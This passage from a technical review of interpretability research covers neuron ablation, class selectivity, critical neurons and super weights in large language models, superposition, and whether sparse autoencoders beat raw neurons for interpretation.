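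Their results for groups of neurons are more vulnerable to noise. For each class, they removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the neuron whose removal reduced accuracy for that class the most. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing neurons in random order had a negligible effect, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the search itself, because random removal involves no search.

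That share could be large if the researchers chose the neurons and measured the damage on the same images, and they describe only one validation set. Under the assumptions above, chance alone would make the most damaging of the layer's 256 neurons appear to take about 3.6 points from a class. If such losses added up, they would total about 18 points for five neurons and about 36 for ten. The real noise may be much smaller, but measuring the damage on new images would be a better test.

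### Comparing neurons within one layer

Amjad and colleagues suspected that the original result came partly from comparing neurons in different layers. They ranked neurons by mutual information or KL selectivity and removed them cumulatively, starting from either end of the ranking. If a score indicates importance, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should do less damage than removing neurons at random.

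When they ranked the neurons in both hidden layers of their MNIST networks together by how much information each carried about the class, removing the least informative first did more damage than random removal. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Most first-layer neurons there carried less information about the class than any second-layer neuron, so the procedure removed almost the entire first layer before it reached the second. The second layer builds its class-specific responses from the general features in the first, so it can't produce those responses once the features are gone.

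This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The following invented numbers show how it can happen:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 0.1 bits | 5 points |
| Q | First | 0.2 bits | 8 points |
| R | Second | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
| S | Second | 0.8 bits | 2 points |

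In each layer, the more informative neuron matters more. Across all four neurons, however, the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.6, because the first layer's neurons are less informative but the network depends more on that layer.

The pattern reversed when Amjad and colleagues repeated the analysis one layer at a time. In ReLU networks, removing the neurons with the least mutual information generally did less damage than removing neurons at random, and removing those with the most did more. KL selectivity gave similar results, with some exceptions. For example, in the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than random removal. One possible reason is that KL selectivity reflects only the class a neuron distinguishes best. If every high-scoring neuron detects the same class, a network that keeps only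 those neurons can't tell the other classes apart.

The relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose activations always lie between 0 and 1, and unclear in networks trained with batch normalisation. This matters for the dispute because Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks. They also examined each layer of those networks separately. On CIFAR-10, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mixing layers therefore can't fully explain their result. The evidence that selective neurons matter more within a layer comes from small, fully connected ReLU networks and may not apply to other designs.

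### Redundancy can hide a neuron's importance

Removing a single neuron shows only what the network loses while all its other neurons still work. Suppose two identical neurons each have an activation of 4 for cats and 0 for everything else, and each feeds into the cat score with a weight of 0.5. Together they give every cat a cat score of 4, while the other classes always score 1. Removing either neuron lowers the cat score to 2, and the network still recognises every cat. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the network misses every cat, even though testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

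Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation for this reason. They cite an earlier experiment by Meyes and colleagues on a small network trained on MNIST, in which removing two neurons together often caused more damage than removing each one separately did in total.

In their own CIFAR-10 networks, some layers had much more redundancy than others. Only about 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, which has 500 neurons, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy. But the researchers had to remove about 250 to disable the network, so most of the informative neurons in that layer were replaceable.

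Neurons can also be informative only in combination, which a score for single neurons can't detect. In the first layer of the same networks, activations varied a lot between images, but single neurons carried little information about the class. Ranking those neurons by mutual information predicted the damage only slightly better than a random order. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to information that only several neurons together carry.

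### Networks that memorise are easier to damage

Some networks rely more on single neurons than other networks do. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that networks could fit those images only by memorising them. They then removed neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the true labels, and were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the neurons at once.

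One explanation is that memorising thousands of unrelated answers takes more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so removing neurons at random is more likely to destroy something the network needs. A similar difference appeared among 200 networks of the same design trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that ablation curves could therefore help researchers choose between trained networks.

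Dropout trains a network to work with some of its neurons missing, but it doesn't make every network robust to ablation. When MNIST networks were trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, both the memorising networks and the others kept nearly all their accuracy on the training images until they had lost that share of neurons. Beyond that point, the memorising networks deteriorated much faster. A memorising network could keep its accuracy at first by copying its information just often enough to survive dropout. Its neurons would then seem unimportant in small ablations and crucial in larger ones.

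### Ablating to zero or to the mean

The value a researcher substitutes for a neuron's activation also affects how important the neuron seems. Fixing a neuron at its mean activation, ā, is equivalent to removing it and changing the bias b of each neuron it feeds into:

b′ = b + wā

where w is the weight between the two neurons. Fixing it at zero leaves the bias as it was.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is milder than setting it to its mean if the neuron is usually off, but the mean is milder if the neuron is always on. Neuron A of the toy layer is usually off, so setting it to zero affects only images of cats, while setting it to its mean affects every image. Neuron C is always on, with activations from 1 to 4. With a weight of 0.5, it normally adds between 0.5 and 2 to the next neuron's total. Setting it to its mean adds 1.25, a typical amount, while setting it to zero adds nothing,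 which never happens normally.

Morcos and colleagues found that ablation to the mean did more damage than ablation to zero, but Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, ablation to zero did less damage, especially in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, ablation to the mean sometimes did less. Overall, the mean was sometimes less damaging in the first layer, and zero was less damaging in the second layer most of the time. The toy example suggests this may be because neurons in later layers are more selective and so may be off for more of the images, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

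### Are large weights a sign of importance?

Engineers who shrink networks by removing parts of them, which is called pruning, often begin with the smallest weights. For a whole neuron, they can add up the absolute values of its incoming weights, which gives the L1 norm:

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Zhou and colleagues found that in AlexNet, removing neurons with a larger L1 norm tended to cause larger drops in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the most affected class. Selectivity predicted only the drop on the most affected class. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and norm in their ImageNet network and a negative one on CIFAR-10, which fits their view that selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

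In the more recent *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the largest weights in convolutional networks are also the most important. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so they removed connections rather than whole neurons. They ranked all the weights by absolute value and, separately, by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. Only about a quarter of the weights in the top 10% by size were also in the top 10% by effect. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be 10%, so large weights were more likely than others to be important, but most were not among the most important.

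The true overlap may be larger. In a big network, removing one weight out of millions changes accuracy so little that the ranking by effect is mostly noise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their overlap figures for smaller weights are also hard to interpret. By their formula, the ten groups of weights should average an overlap of 1, but the highest reported value is only slightly above 0.25.

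Changing many weights at once gave clearer results. When the researchers added the same small amount to the largest 10% of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 45 points. It fell by 6.3 points when they did the same to a random 10%, and by 1.3 points for the smallest 10%. Dividing the largest weights by a constant lowered accuracy by 79 points, but this exaggerates their importance because dividing changes large weights more than small ones.

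Chen and colleagues also tested whether networks could recover from losing weights. They fixed a tenth of the weights at zero and trained the rest for another 20 rounds. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered on CIFAR-10 unless the missing weights were the largest tenth. Accuracy then stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing. When they divided the largest weights into finer groups, only losing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage. They report no measure of variation between runs, but the results suggest that a large weight is not necessarily important, though a very small share of the largest ones may be hard to replace.

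### A few neurons can cripple a language model

Most of the evidence from image classifiers suggests that a network can lose any single neuron without much overall damage. Large language models can be far more fragile. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights for the smallest group of neurons whose removal would make each model collapse. They added random noise to the representation of a short Wikipedia passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set neurons to zero in that order until perplexity was at least ten times its original value.

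This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. Three were enough for Gemma-7B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. A model that guesses evenly among all its tokens has a perplexity equal to the number of tokens, which is at most a few hundred thousand, so Gemma-7B was giving the correct next token a far lower probability than guessing would. Qwen2.5-32B needed the most neurons, 45, and its perplexity rose only from 7 to 101.

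Three models with about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills after between 3 and 7 neurons were removed. Guessing would earn more than zero on the multiple-choice tests among these, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Removing these critical neurons damages everything the model does, not just a few classes as removing the bed neuron does.

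Most of the critical neurons were in the down-projection, the weights that turn a layer's hidden activations into the output it adds to the residual stream. These "neurons" therefore appear to be coordinates of that output, each combining contributions from many hidden neurons. The hidden neurons were less critical. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the 10 highest-ranked hidden neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5, and masking 1,000 raised it to 498.

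Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in two Llama models. The table gives the highest perplexity they found for each number of masked neurons.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing the four neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, as with the two identical cat neurons. The sudden collapse shows that the model needs at least one of the four, but it doesn't show how they work together. For the other models, the search removed neurons in a fixed order, so the larger groups may include some that are not needed for the collapse.

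The number of neurons that must be masked before a model collapses also varies widely among models that process both images and text. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked neurons step by step and found that LLaVA collapsed at step 5, but InstructBLIP only at step 1,200. Before collapsing, both models produced some meaningless words but kept most of their ability to understand the input.

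Even a single weight can be critical. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six weights to zero in each of five language models. Yu and colleagues had earlier located these weights by looking for unusually large activations. Performance collapsed in all five models. Setting one weight to zero in Mistral-7B reduced its score on school science questions from 80% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

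In five other models, the researchers instead chose the two largest weights in the down-projection. Setting these to zero had almost no effect, even though the largest weights in one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, which had collapsed. Size alone is therefore not enough to find a critical weight. The five models may still have critical parts, because the search differed as well as the models, and Qin and colleagues made the same Qwen model collapse by masking 11 neurons.

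A weight whose removal damages a model may be a poor choice for further training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B, its score on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the down-projection raised the score from 61% to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

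## Does a network need class-selective neurons?

Ablating neurons in a trained network can't show whether it needed to develop class-selective neurons. Training adjusts all the weights together, so each neuron's weights suit the activations of the others. Removing a cat neuron may lower accuracy on cats even if the network could have learned to recognise them equally well without one. If accuracy doesn't fall, another neuron may carry the same information. Meta AI (2020) compares the problem to studying a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. To find out whether selective neurons contribute to a network's performance or only accompany it, researchers have to train networks with fewer of them and measure how well those networks perform.

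### Adding selectivity to the training objective

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

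If α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. To get the mean selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos averaged the selectivity index over the feature maps in each layer and then over the layers, so that later layers, which have more feature maps, don't dominate. They left out the output layer because its neurons have to be class-selective.

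With α = −1, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the second term of the loss by 0.13. The total loss therefore falls as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. The cross-entropy would rise by 0.13 if the probability of the correct class fell by about 12% of its value for every image.

Leavitt and Morcos trained three kinds of convolutional network, with 20 random starting points for each value of α. They trained one on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the other two on CIFAR-10. The table shows the effects of reducing selectivity.

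| Network and data | Normal selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

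ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%, but the other two networks did not improve. The gain may not come specifically from reducing selectivity, since many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting. The results from all three networks better support the more modest claim that a network can lose most of its class selectivity with little loss of accuracy.

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%. Many neurons in ResNet20 had stopped responding to any image, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. But accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos kept every neuron active by replacing ReLU with a version that lets part of each negative total through. At α = 0.7, ResNet20's accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, but most of its neurons still responded to more than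 80% of images, so they had not become selective by shutting off for nearly all of them.

The effect also depended on the layer. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Reducing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Early layers therefore seem to need class selectivity less than late ones do.

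A network could lower its selectivity index without making its neurons less specific, by adding a constant to their activations and cancelling it in the next layer's biases. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, which such a constant can't affect because it leaves the order of the activations unchanged. Precision fell along with the index, which suggests that the neurons did become less specific.

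### Did the selectivity move to combinations of neurons?

A network could also hide its selectivity from the penalty by spreading it over several neurons. Suppose one neuron gives 8 for cats and another gives 8 for dogs, and both give 0 for everything else. The network could replace them with two mixtures:

| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
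| q | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Both indices fall from 1 to 0.71, but the next layer can recover the original cat neuron by computing (4p − 2q)/3. The selectivity would still exist, in a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring differences that a reversible linear mixture could produce. If the penalty had only mixed the neurons, a network trained with it should differ from an ordinary network about as much as two networks trained with the same penalty differ from each other. It differed more from the ordinary network for every negative α in ResNet20 and for all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore did more than mix the neurons, but this result doesn't show that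 it removed selectivity.

In the second test, the researchers searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest selectivity index, then measured that index on new images. This estimates the highest selectivity a network has in any set of directions at right angles to each other. The estimate was always higher than the selectivity of the neurons, as expected from a search for the maximum, but it fell as the penalty increased. Some selectivity had therefore been lost, rather than only moved from single neurons to other directions.

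In the last two convolutional layers, however, the estimate hardly changed with the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations, so the activations must allow these sums to separate the classes. The experiments show that networks can do without strongly class-selective neurons, but they may still need class-selective directions near the output.

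Meta AI concludes that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons if a network without them can recognise cats just as well. This goes further than the evidence, because a network trained in the ordinary way may still use its selective neurons even if another network could manage without them. For example, removing Zhou and colleagues' bed neuron lowered accuracy for bedrooms and youth hostels.

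### Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

The results so far are for clean test images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same method on images with natural corruptions, such as blur and noise, and on images with adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a particular network fail.

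Networks with less selectivity were more robust to corrupted images. On corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18's average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17% when selectivity was reduced (α = −2), and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet20, tested on CIFAR-10, improved on 14 of 19. Increasing selectivity either made no difference or made the networks less robust.

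Part of the gain could come from better accuracy on clean images. An earlier version of the study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), therefore divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, ResNet18 still improved on 12 of the 15 corruption types at the highest severity, so better clean accuracy can't explain the whole gain.

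Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. Networks with more selectivity withstood two such attacks better, once the pixel changes were large enough to outweigh differences in accuracy on unaltered images. The simpler attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. The stronger attack repeats this in many small steps, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels in total.

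Leavitt and Morcos found a possible reason why networks with high selectivity are more robust to attacks. In those networks, a small change to the image changed the output less, and how strongly it affected a neuron varied more from image to image. In networks with low selectivity, many neurons therefore react more consistently, which an attack can exploit. Some networks only appear robust because the calculation behind the attack gives misleading directions, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it doesn't fully explain the result.

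Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. AugMix, a training method that improves robustness to corruptions, reduced selectivity about as much as a weak penalty with α between −0.1 and −0.2. Training on adversarial images increased selectivity, and stronger attacks increased it more. They conclude that robustness and selectivity affect each other. But these training methods also change a network in other ways, which may explain the change in selectivity.

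Selectivity made no clear difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. So the trade-off doesn't extend to every kind of difficult image.

### Selectivity during training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn class selectivity when they can do well with so little of it. They followed ResNet-50, which has four modules of several layers each, as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). Most of the rise came within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of that epoch. Over the next few epochs, selectivity fell in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

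They also ablated neurons at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. This did more damage in early epochs than in later ones in the first and third modules, but the pattern was less clear in the second. In all three modules, ablating random neurons did even more damage throughout training. Ablating selective neurons was more damaging than ablating random ones only in the last module.

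To test whether the early rise helps the network learn, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three modules, with α = −20.

| When they applied the penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start, for 60 epochs | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, with recovery by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Accuracy close to normal |

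These results suggest that selectivity matters most in the first epoch. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse with a penalty on selectivity from the start than with one from epoch 5. But ResNet-50 recovered once the penalty ended, so the early harm is not permanent. More precisely, a network has trouble learning under a strong penalty, but can keep what it has already learned when the same penalty begins later.

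The strength of the penalty may be part of the problem. With α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss. A network that guesses evenly among the 1,000 ImageNet classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9, so the penalty could compete with the classification task at the start of training. With α = −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. Increasing selectivity during the first epochs also harmed learning, at every strength tested. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks normally learn about the right amount of selectivity. But any strong pressure on the activations might disrupt early training. Testing an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to class would help distinguish these explanations.

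When Leavitt and Morcos set α between −2 and 1, ResNet18 needed up to 51 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy, compared with 35 in ordinary training. A network can therefore reach good accuracy even if changing its selectivity slows training.

### Is the network nearly linear at first?

Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective neurons appear early because the network is close to linear at the start of training. In a linear network, each layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the whole network is equivalent to a single layer. An early layer that learns a crude sign of a class, such as the colour orange for tigers, could then pass it almost unchanged to the output. ResNets also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make this shortcut easier. As training continues, the network would learn better features and rely less on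 the shortcut.

The evidence comes from centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers represent the same images. The first module was very similar to the last module and the output layer in the first few epochs, and much less similar later. We would expect this if early layers passed their features on with little change.

But similarity between layers measures linearity only indirectly. A linear layer can differ considerably from the layer before it if it discards much of its input, and a nonlinear layer can remain similar if it adds only a little to what the skip connection carries. A more direct test would compare the network's outputs with those of its best linear approximation at each stage of training.

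Another difficulty for the near-linearity explanation is that selectivity rose early only in the last two modules of ResNet18 and ResNet34. These networks have fewer nonlinear layers than ResNet-50, so there is no obvious reason why they should be less linear at first. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that their smaller depth and number of feature maps may explain the difference. Near-linearity is still a plausible reason for the early rise, but they haven't tested it by making a network more or less linear. They also say they don't yet know how the rise helps the network learn.

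### Batch normalisation and dropout

Some common training methods affect selectivity without targeting it. Batch normalisation adjusts each neuron's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Morcos and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it. The networks trained without it had many highly selective feature maps. Batch normalisation made feature maps much less selective but increased the mutual information between each map and the class.

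This is possible because a neuron can be informative without preferring a single class. Suppose a neuron is either off or on at a fixed level, and there are ten equally common classes:

| The neuron is on for | Selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All images of one class | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| All images of five classes | 0.38 | 1 bit |

The second neuron is less selective but more informative. Batch normalisation might favour neurons like this because it centres their values before the ReLU. If the learned shift is small and the values are roughly symmetrical, each neuron will be on for about half of the images. The experiment did not test this explanation.

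The networks with batch normalisation also lost less accuracy when Morcos and colleagues removed neurons at random. But lower selectivity may not be the cause, because batch normalisation changes other aspects of training too. This is one reason Leavitt and Morcos wanted to control selectivity directly. Their networks used batch normalisation, so their results don't show how much selectivity a network without batch normalisation could lose without becoming less accurate.

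The evidence that dropout also reduces selectivity is weaker. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* credits Morcos and colleagues with showing this, but they tested only how dropout affects memorisation and robustness to ablation. Networks trained with dropout took longer to memorise shuffled labels and did so less well, which doesn't show whether their neurons became less selective.

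### Related experiments in transformers

There appears to be no direct replication of these selectivity experiments since 2023, either in transformers or in other networks. The closest work is by Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, who discouraged neurons from responding to only one feature. They suspected that larger models do better partly because they have fewer such neurons. Their method uses no class labels. It scores how unusual a neuron's current activation z is, given its mean z̄ and variance S² on earlier inputs:

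score = (z − z̄)² / S²

If a neuron's activation has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, an activation of 7 for a cat would score 9. A high score does not show that a neuron is class-selective, because a single odd image could also produce one.

To discourage such a neuron, Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of its activation and add 8, so that the next layer receives −7 + 8, the mean of 1, and has to rely on other neurons. If a higher value would reduce the loss, training can raise the 1 to 2 only by lowering the neuron's activation from 7 to 6. Subtracting 6 from the activation would also give 1, but training would then raise this to 2 by increasing the activation from 7 to 8.

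They used the method while fine-tuning BERT on language tasks and Swin, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. BERT's average score rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 when they tuned the method's settings. The two smaller sizes of Swin gained 0.2 points and the largest gained nothing. With tuning, Swin's gains were between 0.1 and 0.3 points. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) extends the approach to pretraining, with models about 30 times larger.

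The small gains in Swin may not come from having fewer specialised neurons. The simple subtraction method made the targeted neurons slightly more specialised by Wang and colleagues' measure, yet it did about as well as the untuned reversed method, gaining 0.1 and 0.2 points in the two smaller models and nothing in the largest. Interfering with unusually active neurons might help for another reason, such as making the network less dependent on any one of them, as dropout does.

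## Is a single neuron the right unit, or is a direction across neurons?

Even a network without strongly class-selective neurons may need class-selective directions near its output. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as twice the first neuron minus the second. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of zero on every other neuron. Many language-model researchers came to prefer directions because they believed networks store more features than they have neurons. Work from 2025 and 2026 has challenged that preference.

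### Three features in two dimensions

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then try to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in h. Suppose three features share two dimensions, the biases are zero, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

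| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and any two different directions give −0.5. The readings are therefore:

| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU |
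|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If only one feature is active, the other two readings are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the network recovers the input exactly. If two are active, it recovers both at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

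The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If three features are each active in 1% of inputs, independently of one another, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to 57% if each feature is active in half of the inputs. Output classes suit the scheme particularly well because an image with a single label has only one class.

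Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned to store more features, at overlapping angles, when the features were rarely active. Networks trained on features that were often active stored only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. Networks without the ReLU never stored features at overlapping angles. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

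In the example, the first coordinate responds to all three features and the second responds to features 2 and 3. Whichever axes we choose, every coordinate responds to at least two features, which makes it polysemantic. This is because a coordinate doesn't respond to a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the coordinate's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be at right angles to a given axis. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones.

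But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotation alone can cause this. If a layer of two neurons represents two features as directions at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. The layer has as many neurons as features, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron.

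### Why the neuron axes are still special

In some parts of a network, the axes are arbitrary. If the next layer only takes weighted sums, it can undo any rotation of the activations, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

A ReLU changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. It turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes so that the first one points towards (1, −1), the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0), and a ReLU on the new axes leaves it unchanged, so the result depends on which axes the ReLU uses. Elhage and colleagues call the axes that a function like ReLU acts on a privileged basis, and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them.

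This favours putting a feature on its own neuron. Suppose two features f and g share a neuron whose total is f − g. If both are equally strong, the total is 0, the same as if neither were present. Separate neurons would pass on both features. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons, though, because the benefit of storing extra features may outweigh some interference. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, concept detectors were lost, which suggests that at least some trained networks use the neuron axes.

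### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations, a, as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, it computes

f = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

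â = W_D f + b_D

and training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The list f has one value for each dictionary item, and each column of W_D is the direction of one item. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large values in f, which pushes most of them to zero. A sparse autoencoder with the three directions from the example as its dictionary could assign one item to each feature, although the layer has only two dimensions.

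A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes a set of activations.

Both methods have known faults. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) lists shrinkage, in which the autoencoder gives features values that are too low because its loss penalises larger values. If a single feature has a true strength of 1 and the autoencoder gives it a value of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature gets a value of 0.9.

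The penalty can also distort what an item represents. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose these two concepts have directions at right angles, each concept has a strength of 1, and every dictionary direction has length 1. With separate items for "pig" and "mammal", the values for a pig add up to 2. A single item that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The dictionary then has one item for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. A researcher who labelled the second item "mammal" would see no obvious reason why it is inactive for pigs.

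*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to hidden neurons and found many dictionary items that were easier to interpret than the neurons. But some items never become active, and in a dictionary with twice as many items as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret.

It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary describes the network at all, because a dictionary can do well on several tests without having learned the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders forced to stay close to their random starting weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on these tests.

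### Are neurons harder to interpret than dictionary items?

The usual argument for dictionaries is that their items are easier to interpret than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying the SAEBench tests to neurons in the feed-forward layers (MLPs) of language models. These layers already have the same form as a sparse autoencoder. The neurons' activations correspond to f, and the patterns the neurons add to the residual stream correspond to the dictionary directions.

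One version used all the neurons, and another kept only the ten highest activations for each token. The table shows some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Unit | Description score | Probing score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder items | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Transcoder items | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Ten highest neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
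| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

For the description score, a language model summarises the texts that activate a unit and then uses the summary to predict whether new texts will activate it. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the units most relevant to a property, such as sentiment. On both tests, trained neurons scored almost as well as the dictionaries. The autoencoder did better at separating correlated properties, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues warn that those scores are highly unstable.

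Neurons in the untrained model had a higher probing score than the ten highest neurons of the trained model, so a good score is weak evidence that a unit reflects something the model learned. The ten highest neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. The description score of 0.77 therefore applies to a version of the layer that leaves out most of that variance.

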